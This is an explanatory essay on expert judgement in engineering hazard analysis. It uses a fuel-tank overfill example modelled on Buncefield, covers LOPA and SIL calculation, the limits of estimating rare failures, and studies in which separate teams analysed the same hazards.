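# Expert judgement in hazard analysis: subjectivity, its effect on safety cases, and structured elicitation

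## Hazard analysis and the points where judgement enters

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, usually followed by a rating of the risk. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a full petrol tank with the pump still running. Engineers analyse hazards in chemical plants, aircraft, railways, cars and medical devices, and do much of this before the system has any operating record. Companies use the results to decide which safeguards to build and to show a regulator that they have built enough.

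The accidents that matter most have the fewest past cases to count. Analysts fill the gap with expert judgement, meaning a figure or decision based on what a competent person believes. Rosqvist (2003), in *On the use of expert judgement in the qualification of risk assessment*, argued that most steps of the work require it, from identifying hazards to comparing remedies.

### One tank, from hazard to safeguard

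Suppose a depot has a petrol tank that takes fifty pipeline deliveries a year, each lasting about seventeen and a half hours. An operator calculates how much room the tank has, starts the transfer, watches a level gauge and stops the flow. If the level rises too high, a separate alarm sounds and the operator closes a valve. The company wants to know whether it also needs an automatic shut-off and, if so, how reliable it must be.

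The tank in this example is invented, but a similar accident happened at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire on 11 December 2005. A tank gauge stopped moving at about 03.00 while petrol kept arriving. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, the tank began to overflow at around 05.20, the protection that should have cut off the supply apparently did not operate, and the vapour exploded at 06.01. British fuel companies then sent analyses of their own tanks to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examines fifteen of these and shows what the analysts wrote at each step.

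Someone first has to decide what the system includes. It could stop at the tank's inlet valve, or it could include the pumps at the far end of the pipeline and the telephone line to the people who run them. Chambers and colleagues found that the studies of petrol deliveries by ship left out the reliability of the ship's pumps and valves and of the radios. Choosing to study overflow also sets a boundary, since a tank can leak through its floor or walls too.

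The company would probably look for hazards inside that boundary with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A leader and a team from several disciplines go through the design drawings and, at each pipe, vessel or action, combine a guide word such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with what the designer intended. "More" applied to the tank level gives overfilling, and the team then looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues write in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that the technique can give very complete coverage, but that the result depends critically on how skilfully the leader and team interpret the guide words. A team can consider the right deviation and still miss a cause. Rushton and colleagues also surveyed ten offshore operators and found that a large majority had rewritten the industry's guidelines to suit themselves.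 Some recorded only the items that called for action, while others made an entry for every guide word.

The team also has to decide which scenarios are credible and when to stop looking. Rosqvist, who ran such sessions with eight to fifteen people, typically collected 50 to 100 ideas in three or four hours and reduced them to 20 to 40 scenarios. He conceded that it is unclear what would make the list complete. The Buncefield explosion shows that these decisions can matter a great deal. According to the UK Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), analysts before the explosion would have expected an overflowing tank to cause a pool fire or a limited flash fire, with perhaps one death on the site. They had not recognised how much vapour petrol gives off as it cascades down the side of a tank.

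Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts instead. The team lists each component and the ways it can fail, then traces the effect of each failure and scores it. The tank gauge, for example, might stick, read low or lose power. In many versions, the team scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection separately, then multiplies the scores to rank the failures. The team must judge how finely to divide the system, which failures to include and what scores to give. Because it considers failures one at a time, it can easily overlook combinations.

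A fault tree handles combinations. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down to more basic failures, joining them with AND where all must happen and OR where any one is enough. For independent failures, AND means multiplying the probabilities; OR means, for small probabilities, roughly adding them. One company in the review calculated in this way the chance that its gauge alarm and the supervisor's response would fail. Either the gauge fails (0.017173) and the supervisor misses the false reading (0.021), or the supervisor fails to act (0.07822), or the telephone fails (0.000158):

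0.017173 × 0.021 + 0.07822 + 0.000158 ≈ 0.0787

The supervisor's failure to act accounts for more than 99% of the result, so the five-digit arithmetic in effect depends on one estimate of how a person will behave. Chambers and colleagues noticed that all but one of the inputs differed from the sources the company cited.

### From frequency to a required SIL

The fuel companies used layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, a simplified calculation that follows each cause through the safeguards to the harm. In words, the formula is:

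frequency of harm = sum over all causes of (frequency of the cause × probability that the necessary conditions hold × probability that each protection layer fails × probability of each further circumstance that the harm requires)

For the invented tank, a plausible set of inputs looks like this.

| Input | Value | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks | 0.1 a year | Which failure data fit this gauge on this site |
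| Tank is filling at the time | 0.1 | Whether operators would notice an earlier fault before filling starts |
| Operator miscalculates the room in the tank | 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year | How error-prone the task is here |
| Alarm, or the response to it, fails | 0.19 | Whether the alarm is independent of the causes |
| Weather is calm enough for a vapour cloud | 0.5 | Which weather record to use |
| Cloud ignites | 0.5 | What ignition sources it would reach |
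| Someone dies | 1 | Who is nearby, and when |

The result is (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05) × 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.0029 fatal explosions a year, which is one every 350 years. If the company's limit is 0.00001 a year, the automatic shut-off may fail on at most 0.0035 of the occasions when it is needed, which is its required probability of failure on demand. Engineers sort these requirements into safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 from 0.01 to 0.001, and so on by factors of ten up to SIL 4. The depot therefore needs a SIL 2 shut-off, which it must design, test and maintain more rigorously than a SIL 1 device.

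Those inputs are all plausible, but most are open to dispute. Under the process industry's standard, BS EN 61511, an analyst may not claim a dangerous failure rate lower than 0.00001 an hour, about 0.1 a year, for an ordinary control system. Chambers and colleagues found analysts treating this limit as a measured failure rate for their gauges, with no evidence from the gauges themselves. Estimates of human error also varied. One company assumed an error probability of 0.001 for working out the room in a tank, while another arrived at 0.048 for a broadly similar task after a site-specific study. Using 0.048 in the example raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

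Independence is harder to see in a table. For example, the operator who miscalculated the space left in the tank may also be the person who has to respond to the alarm. Under the most cautious approach in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, an analyst gives no credit for that operator's response, and the depot then needs SIL 3.

Ignition probabilities in the fifteen analyses ranged from 0.03 to 0.9. The sites and fuels differed, so some of the spread may not reflect disagreement, but the analysts seldom justified their figures. In the example, using 0.03 would lower the requirement to SIL 1.

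The analyst must also make decisions to classify the harm. The Process Safety Leadership Group recommended assuming that anyone within 250 metres of the tank wall is killed unless a specially designed building protects them. It also recommended taking normal night-time staffing as the base case, because calm weather is more common at night. An analyst who pictures a weekday with tanker drivers and visitors on site will count more deaths. A higher count can move the accident into a more severe column of the group's risk matrix, a grid of frequency against severity with separate columns for one death, two to ten, and eleven to fifty. For two to ten deaths, a frequency below one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable", while a frequency between one in a million and one in ten thousand is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The invented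 company's limit falls in that middle region. A limit of one in a million, which thirteen of the fifteen real studies used, would raise the requirement to SIL 3.

The company finally puts all this into a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. Offshore, as Rushton and colleagues explain, the operator has to demonstrate that any further sacrifice of time, money and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Someone must decide what counts as "grossly" disproportionate and which doubts to show the reader. Only one of the fifteen fuel-tank studies included a sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation with a changed input to see whether the conclusion still holds, and that one varied a single input.

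### What "subjective" can mean

People who call such an analysis subjective may have quite different complaints in mind.

They may mean that the result depends on who did the work. A second competent team studies the same tank and asks for SIL 1. This is a defect if the company presents the SIL as something the tank requires, because the choice of team has determined how much protection the depot buys. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, describe the same problem in car safety, where results vary between experts and for the same expert at different times.

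People who call a probability subjective may mean that it expresses a degree of belief. That is reasonable when there is no record to count from. Nobody has observed how often vapour from a particular tank ignites, so an ignition probability of 0.5 can only summarise what the analyst knows about nearby engines, boilers and switches. Experts can still be asked for such beliefs systematically. Rosqvist asked maritime experts to imagine, say, 1,000 manoeuvres to avoid running aground and to judge how many would fail, with a range to express their doubt. Two analysts with different information can reasonably hold different beliefs, so some of the disagreement between teams is legitimate. One way to find out how much is to have the teams share what they know and see whether their estimates converge.

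Or they may mean that the result contains a value judgement. Failure data cannot settle how rare a multiple-death explosion must be before a company may stop spending on prevention. Somebody has to choose, and the choice is not a defect if it is open and the right person makes it. In Rosqvist's division of roles, the decision-maker supplies the criteria and the technical experts supply the quantities. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, likewise want a clear line between expert estimates and value judgements. A value judgement becomes a problem when it is hidden inside an estimate. For example, an analyst who thinks a SIL 2 shut-off is too expensive can lower the ignition probability from 0.5 to 0.1, which reduces the requirement to SIL 1. Khastgir and colleagues see a similar incentive in the car industry, where a higher ASIL (the automotive version of the SIL) means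 higher development costs.

### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability is the degree to which a repeated analysis gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the analysis describes the real hazards and risks. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) treats both as requirements for a scientific risk assessment, though it uses the more common word "reliability" for repeatability. Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, distinguished three grades of repeatability, which Khastgir and colleagues adopted:

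- The analysis gives the same result when the same team, in practice, runs the same method again.
- Different teams get the same result with the same method and data.
- Different teams get the same result with the same scope and objectives, but a free choice of method and data.

The easiest test of the tank analysis is to ask the original team to repeat it next year. A harder test is to give a second team the same LOPA procedure and failure tables, and a much harder one is to ask that team only whether the tank is safe enough. Agreement between teams that use the same table is weak evidence that they would agree without it.

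Agreement between analysts is weak evidence that they are right. In nine of the fifteen fuel-tank studies, at least one protection layer has a failure probability of exactly 0.19, which is the result of giving the equipment and the operator a 0.1 chance of failure each and combining them with OR. Chambers and colleagues traced the usual 0.1 to the standard's example tables and found no supporting evidence from the sites. The analysts agree because they copied from the same source. Khastgir and colleagues report more generally that having everyone use one method makes the results more similar and easier to compare, but does not make them accurate. Analysts' shared expectation before the Buncefield explosion was also wrong, because they expected a pool fire.

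Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two teams' estimates of the frequency of the same event differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever the true frequency. Rae and Alexander call repeatability a prerequisite for accuracy in this sense.

Some researchers would object to judging an analysis by its accuracy, because they regard risk as something people construct. They judge an analysis by how well its makers justify their choices. Rae and Alexander answer that the need for accuracy depends on what the analysis is for. A document that only explains how managers reached a decision need not be accurate, but an estimate that determines whether the depot installs a shut-off must describe the depot accurately.

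They compare estimates of that kind to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If there are 250, a guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. An estimator may also give a credible interval, a range that should contain the true number with a stated probability, such as "between 240 and 260, with 90% confidence". A narrower range is more useful, but only if the stated confidence is justified, which can't be judged from one jar. Over many jars, an estimator is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true number nine times in ten, and overconfident if the ranges contain it only six times in ten. An accurate estimator can still be poorly calibrated, because someone can guess close to the number every time and still give ranges too narrow to include it.

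Nobody can check an estimate of the tank's risk directly, as they could by counting the marbles. At the company's limit of one fatal explosion in 100,000 years, an owner of a hundred such tanks would wait a thousand years, on average, to see one. Organisers of structured elicitation, a documented way of collecting expert estimates, therefore often test their experts on other quantities whose true values they know or will soon learn. They must also judge whether skill on those quantities carries over to the tank.

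## Why judgements about rare failures are hard to get right

An engineer can work with petrol tanks for thirty years and never see one explode. There is reason to doubt that engineer's estimate of how often tanks explode, because people become good at estimating by making many estimates and finding out how far off they were. Major accidents are too rare to provide this feedback. Long experience therefore doesn't necessarily improve the estimate, although it may well make the engineer more confident in it.

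Rae and Alexander defend an argument of this form. It works only if skill depends on feedback, accidents are too rare to provide that feedback, and engineers have no other way to make a good estimate. The last condition looks the most doubtful, since engineers know a great deal about how petrol flows, evaporates and burns, even if they have never seen a depot explode.

### Skill and feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that intuition becomes skilled only if the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had enough practice to learn them. They had set out to map their disagreement, since Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgements were usually good and Kahneman had studied professionals whose judgements were often bad, but they found that they mostly agreed. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, who met both conditions, could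 detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Experts who forecast political events years ahead have no reliable cues, and they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience builds expertise only when it brings immediate, accurate feedback.

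The same person can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of weather forecasters, who predict temperature and rain better than hail. Similarly, a process engineer might reliably judge how fast a tank fills, which anyone can check the same day, but not how often its vapour ignites.

Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed the psychological research for people who assess safety-critical systems. Strigini argues that to judge well, an expert needs to have seen many similar problems, learned the right answers, and had information that bears on those answers. Meteorologists are well placed because they forecast constantly, soon see the result, and work for employers who score them and tie pay and promotion partly to the scores. An engineer who judges that a product will fail less than once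 in a billion hours would need to have watched several similar products achieve that rate, and nobody has. Strigini concludes that it is more reasonable to trust an expert who predicts that a system will miss its target than one who predicts success, because the pessimist may have seen such failures.

People can misjudge even frequent outcomes if they don't keep a record of them. In one experiment that Strigini cites, software engineers consistently believed they found more bugs by testing programs than by reading them, but the experimenters' log showed the opposite.

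### How long a clean record would have to be

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate r would survive it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Years of continuous running |
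|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 34 |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 340 |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 |

For safety functions that work continuously, the top row is the most lenient limit of SIL 1 and the bottom row is the strictest limit of SIL 4. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international standard IEC 61508 that follows the same rule.

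A similar calculation applies to equipment that acts only on demand. The invented depot's shut-off is allowed to fail on at most 0.0035 of demands, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 860 demands without a failure. The shut-off is needed when both the operator and the alarm fail to stop the filling, which happens about 0.011 times a year, so 860 real demands would take roughly 75,000 years. With weekly tests, the depot could reach 860 demands in under seventeen years, provided that a test resembles a real overfill closely enough.

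These runs assume the most favourable evidence possible. An ordinary clean record is much less informative. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) point out in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that if an analyst predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that the analyst was right. Even if the true rate is one in a thousand years, a thousand times the prediction, the plant has a 96% chance of reaching forty years without an accident, so nearly all analysts, good or bad, will retire with the same record.

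A target can still be meaningful even if nobody can demonstrate it in advance. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that one failure in a billion hours means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, which is not an absurd requirement. A fleet also accumulates hours much faster than a single machine. A thousand identical devices would collect 300,000 hours in less than two weeks. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests a step-by-step approach, using the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had made more than 62 million flights at the time. A regulator would first ask for enough confidence to cover six months of flying by a few aircraft, then use that experience to justify the next six months with more of them.

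This approach gives real feedback, but passengers are on board while it accumulates, and it is of little use for a one-off chemical plant. It also works only if the future resembles the past. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for 35,040 hours, then fail on 29 February 2020. They also object that running a million copies for an hour each does not show whether one copy will survive its second hour. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that when an assessor doubts that successive tests are independent, confidence grows more slowly than in the usual calculation and can eventually fall as tests without failures accumulate. Presumably this is because a very long run without failures is also what one would expect if the tests kept repeating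 each other.

Cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, but argue that the doubt shifts to other questions, such as whether the simulator and the program that checks its answers can be trusted. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what a tester can show depends on the system, the budget and the evidence available.

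Accidents are too rare to provide feedback on the final number in most hazard analyses, but many of the inputs can be checked because they describe events that happen often enough to be counted, such as gauges sticking and operators miscalculating. A depot that logged these events could correct its analysts' estimates within a few years, although the fuel companies in the Buncefield review mostly had no such site data.

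### Where an expert's advantage could come from

Rae and Alexander consider three advantages an expert might have over anyone else: private information, knowledge of causes, and a general talent for forecasting.

An expert's private information helps when past cases resemble the one being judged. Even insurance underwriters, who see mortality figures all the time, estimated such risks only slightly better than lay people did in an experiment designed to match the underwriters' daily work. For a major accident there are too few past cases, and the expert may rely on cases that differ in some important way. Rae and Alexander report that experts asked to forecast beyond their data gave narrower ranges than lay people but were no more accurate.

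A company's private record of successful projects is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has met its target in all n previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because when targets are very strict, nobody knows whether the ten products really met them.

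The best reason to trust experts about rare failures is probably their knowledge of causes. A structural engineer can calculate the load that would break a bridge without having seen it collapse. Richard Feynman likewise trusted engineering analysis, though he mocked the "engineering judgement" behind NASA's Space Shuttle estimates. Rae and Alexander accept that experts plausibly deserve extra weight here, especially when a few physical laws from a single field determine the outcome, as in fire and explosion modelling. Strigini adds that experts are probably fairly good at finding errors in a design, because they recognise patterns that they have seen go wrong before. They are less reliable at noticing what is missing, and experiments with incomplete fault trees have examined this problem directly.

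Experts can be wrong even about a well-defined physical question. Strigini describes an experiment in which engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before it collapsed. Their predictions fell into two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95% limits that either group had given. The forecaster J. Scott Armstrong argues that a little knowledge of a field helps with forecasting, but that more adds nothing. That seems too strong for bridges, where calculation is clearly better than guessing, but it may be right about questions that depend on people and organisations.

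The larger difficulty is that an accident usually involves several mechanisms. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes a project divided among a thermal expert, a structural expert and a materials expert. Even if each does sound work, the team can become overconfident, because the failure that matters may lie in a coupling between two models that nobody listed. Safety factors do not protect against a failure left out of the analysis. An excellent calculation of how far petrol vapour spreads does not show how often an operator will misread a gauge, ignore an alarm and fail to reach the pipeline controller by telephone on the same night.

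Some people do seem to have a general talent for forecasting. In a large forecasting competition, researchers identified "superforecasters" who predicted world events unusually well. Rae and Alexander raise two objections to relying on such people to estimate accident risks. First, the questions were mostly about politics and other news, so the winners may simply have known more about current affairs. Second, the organisers found them by checking their past predictions, which can't be done for predictions of rare accidents.

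### How estimates go wrong

Without feedback to correct them, estimates depend more on how people produce them. Most of the experiments on this used lay subjects, and Strigini acknowledges that his review favours pessimistic findings. He uses the experiments as counterexamples to the idea that intuitive estimates deserve trust by default, and as a guide to what an assessor should check. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many of the errors disappear when experimenters ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Strigini accepts that this can help, but doubts that it corrects errors in what people remember and count.

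Anchoring means staying too close to an initial figure. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000, then asking both to estimate the price. The two groups' estimates can be expected to differ by as much as $35,000. The high figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and the low one of Volkswagens, so they estimate from different samples of cars. A LOPA team that starts with the 0.1 in a standard's example table may similarly think of alarms that would justify 0.1.

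Anchoring also distorts estimates of how likely combinations of events are. *Formal Expert Judgement* (Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin, 2005) says that people start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little, so they overestimate "A and B" and underestimate "A or B". Suppose any one of thirty independent faults can disable a system, and each has a 1% chance of being present. The chance that at least one is present is 26%, but an engineer who starts from 1% will probably give a much lower figure. This is a good reason to calculate the probability of a fault tree's top event instead of guessing it.

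Framing affects an expert's judgement through how much information they receive about each part of a problem. An expert who is told little about one part should conclude that its risk is more uncertain, but Rae and Alexander report that experts tend to give answers dominated by the part described in more detail. An analyst whose file on a tank contains twenty pages of operating procedures and one line on the gauge may treat overfilling as mainly an operator problem.

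Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Simola and colleagues describe people who were asked how many committees could be formed from ten people. The median answer was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, but small committees are easier to imagine. Engineers can make the same mistake with accident scenarios. Strigini warns that after discovering one dangerous sequence of events, designers may add a fix for it and regain their trust in the whole analysis. If that sequence was one of many unlikely ones, the fix has barely changed the risk and may have introduced new dangers.

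Overconfidence affected both the embankment engineers and the physicists who measured physical constants. Later corrections to the physicists' values were repeatedly larger than the error bounds they had stated. An engineer predicting when a new machine will first fail may likewise give a narrow range when the evidence supports a much wider one with the same average. Kahneman and Klein attribute some of this overconfidence to people feeling confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. A safety file in which five documents repeat the same unsupported failure rate can therefore be more persuasive than it should be.

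Motivational bias comes from what the expert stands to gain or lose. Admitting doubt, for example, can damage an expert's reputation. Strigini also describes a less deliberate form. Engineers who know that their judgement may decide whether a system kills people can come to see hazards as either serious enough to need a safeguard or too improbable to matter. They then tend to believe that the design already deals with every serious hazard. An engineer who thinks this way about the tank will regard any hazard without a safeguard as negligible, whatever safeguards the design left out.

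More recent evidence also suggests that experience offers limited protection against bias. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers counted the biased arguments that students and practitioners made while discussing software design decisions. One participant proposed parallel processing because it would "surely" speed things up, without considering the overhead of communication between the parts. Practitioners made more biased arguments than students on average, though a workshop on bias also produced a larger reduction among practitioners. The count is a crude measure and does not show that the practitioners' designs were worse.

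### Knowing the subject and stating a probability

An estimate can also be poor because the expert knows the subject but cannot express that knowledge as a number. Simola and colleagues distinguish substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the quantity, from normative expertise, which is skill in expressing beliefs as probabilities. A maintenance technician may know which gauges stick and why, yet be unable to judge whether the chance of a gauge sticking is 0.01 or 0.001. Verbal labels such as "unlikely" do not solve this, because people attach very different numbers to them.

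Strigini notes that a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated but of no use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Training in probability can help experts express what they know, but it cannot supply knowledge they lack. If an engineer cannot defend a failure probability for a new shut-off, it is sometimes better to ask whether it is more reliable than the old one, because the engineer may be able to show that rigorously.

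Analysts can still legitimately use degrees of belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that much of the uncertainty about a safety claim comes from incomplete knowledge, so expert judgement will inevitably remain part of the case. On this view, a belief is a legitimate input if it is coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability, and if its holder will revise it when new evidence arrives. For example, someone who expects the tank to overflow through gauge failure 0.01 times a year cannot coherently expect it to overflow from all causes only 0.005 times a year. Simola and colleagues accordingly treat an estimate as an error if it breaks the rules of probability or if the expert would want to correct it once someone pointed out the problem.

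Coherence is a weak requirement, however, and willingness to revise a belief achieves little when the evidence is thin. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for updating a belief about a constant failure rate. In its simplest form, an assessor who starts with a median time to failure of b hours and then sees t failure-free hours should end with a median of b + t. If the required median is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the assessor must have started with a median of 999,000 hours, so 99.9 per cent of the final figure comes from prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini therefore insist that such a belief needs its own scientific foundation.

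One way to limit the effect of poor judgements is to ask experts to specify less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result after testing. The expert still has to justify the 80%, but does not have to invent the rest of the distribution. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) applies this approach to software that must handle a given number of future demands, and finds that the amount of testing required depends on the limits placed on the initial belief.

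Almost all the useful evidence about the tank will come from sources other than explosions. Analysts can revise their beliefs when an alarm fails a test, another depot reports a near miss, or a second team studies the same drawings and finds a cause the first team missed.

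## Different teams looking for hazards in the same system

Companies rarely pay for the same hazard analysis twice, so they seldom learn what a second team would have found. Competitive procurement is an exception. The UK Ministry of Defence sometimes funds two companies to develop rival designs from the same requirements, and each company must analyse its design's hazards under the same safety standard. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the two companies' hazard logs from one such competition, for equipment mounted on a mobile land platform.

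The two companies worked under conditions about as similar as a real project allows. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Both had dedicated safety engineers whom a ministry assessor judged competent, and they spent almost the same time on the early safety work (344 and 350 hours). An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the design phase. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared the logs again at the end.

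| Stage | Company 1 | Company 2 | On both lists | Different hazards in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 |
| Midpoint, without the extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 |

The extras were enhancements that the ministry considered and later abandoned, so the second row is the fairer one to compare with the third. Some of the hazards that only one company listed were mundane, such as excessive vibration (company 1) and inadequate ventilation (company 2).

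### Estimating how many hazards both companies missed

Biologists have a way of estimating how many animals they have not seen. They catch some, tag them, let them go and later make a second catch. If half the animals in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population. Caseley and colleagues applied this method, called capture-recapture, to the hazard logs. At the midpoint, company 2 had listed 22 of company 1's 46 hazards, or 48%. If company 2 finds 48% of all hazards, its own list of 40 must be 48% of the total, which is therefore about 84. In general:

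estimated total = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and N₁₂ is the number of hazards on both. The midpoint figures give 46 × 40 / 22 ≈ 84, or about 68 without the extras. The final figures give 40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 47. The companies had listed 46 different hazards by then, so they seem to have missed only one.

That is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Caseley and colleagues describe one team that lists 30 hazards and another that lists 20, all of them among the 30. The formula gives a total of 30, which implies that the first team found every hazard, but the second team may have searched quickly and found only the obvious ones.

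The error can be large even when both teams work hard. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 50 obvious and 50 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team lists 45 obvious hazards and 5 obscure ones. They share about 41, nearly all of them obvious, so the formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61. The teams have listed 59 different hazards between them, so they appear to have missed two, but they have missed 41.

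More generally, suppose both teams have the same chance of finding any particular hazard, but this chance varies from one hazard to another, with mean m and variance v. If the true total is N, the formula gives roughly

N / (1 + v/m²)

which is correct only if v is zero. In the example, m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, so the estimate is 100/1.64, or 61. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) reaches the same conclusion for surveys of people, where the simple formula can give a gross underestimate if some people are much easier to reach than others. Software engineers have tested the method on actual inspections of documents for defects. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimation was substantial. The defence contest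 had only two teams, and they shared a safety standard and probably some of the same habits.

The estimate can also be too high, because the companies were designing different equipment. A hazard on only one list may have existed in only one design, and treating it as something the other company missed inflates the total. Caseley and colleagues found that different designs explained some of the discrepancy, but the ministry still thought it worth telling the winning company about some of its potential omissions.

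### What counts as the same hazard

The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared hazards, and an auditor has to judge which entries match. Company 1 wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and company 2 wrote "high audible noise level". The auditor counted these as the same hazard, although the second could also mean that noise gives away a unit's position to the enemy. Company 1 had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while company 2 had only "human error", so an auditor could reasonably count either one match or three.

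This makes the improvement between the two comparisons harder to interpret. The number of matches rose by thirteen, while company 2's list grew by eight and company 1's shrank by five. If company 2 added eight hazards that company 1 already had, those account for eight of the new matches. The other five must come from entries that the companies replaced or reworded, or from a second auditor who matched more generously than the first.

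The two companies chose the same severity category for 23 of the 35 hazards that the auditor had matched. They were one category apart on seven, two apart on three, and three apart (the difference between negligible and catastrophic) on two. Caseley and colleagues found a reasonable explanation for most of the discrepancies. For instance, one design used more toxic materials than the other, so the same hazard would do more harm. This explanation seems sound, even though people can usually find one after the fact, so the 66% agreement probably understates how well the two companies would have agreed about a single design.

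### Two hospital teams and one process

A hospital study removed the difference in design. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, describes an experiment, first published with colleagues in 2009, in which two teams from the same London hospital trust analysed the use of the intravenous antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Too high a dose of either can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist. The teams worked under the same hospital guidelines, met four times for ninety minutes and had the same two facilitators, who gave them the same start and end points.

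The two teams described the process similarly, from prescribing the drug to monitoring its level in the blood. But when each team listed 50 ways it could fail, only 17 were on both lists. Shebl reports this as 17% of the 100 entries, which understates the agreement, since two identical lists would score only 50%. Each team found about a third of the failures the other found. The capture-recapture formula would give a total of about 147 failures, of which the teams had listed 83.

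The teams also disagreed about which failures mattered. Both multiplied the three FMEA scores, each on a scale from one to ten, which is questionable arithmetic but doesn't explain the differences between them. For the failures both teams found, the products added up to 4,518 for the second team and 1,165 for the first. Giving a dose at the wrong time scored 576 with one team and 100 with the other. The teams' top five failures had nothing in common, whereas the order of priorities would have been the same if the second team had simply scored everything more harshly. The first team was most worried about unclear changes to prescriptions and poor monitoring of changes in treatment, and the second about late or incorrectly given doses. The teams made 26 and 39 recommendations, with nine in common.

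Some of the difference between the hospital teams' lists probably came from the teams' membership. The first team included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. The second had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews. No one in either team had taken part in an FMEA before, so experienced analysts might agree more. The defence companies did agree more, but they also had hundreds of hours, and two lists are more likely to share a broad entry such as "human error" than a narrow one such as using the wrong fluid to dilute a drug. Agreement would not have made the hospital lists complete, since Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, later found incidents in the hospital's records that the analysis had not anticipated.

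*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar comparison in a London service for patients taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Two groups of five, matched by occupation, worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a structured "what if" discussion and listed 61. Only 16 of the 72 risks had a full match on the other list, and 14 more had a partial match. None of the 12 risks the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match. Because the groups used different methods for different lengths of time, we cannot tell from the study how much of the disagreement came from the people.

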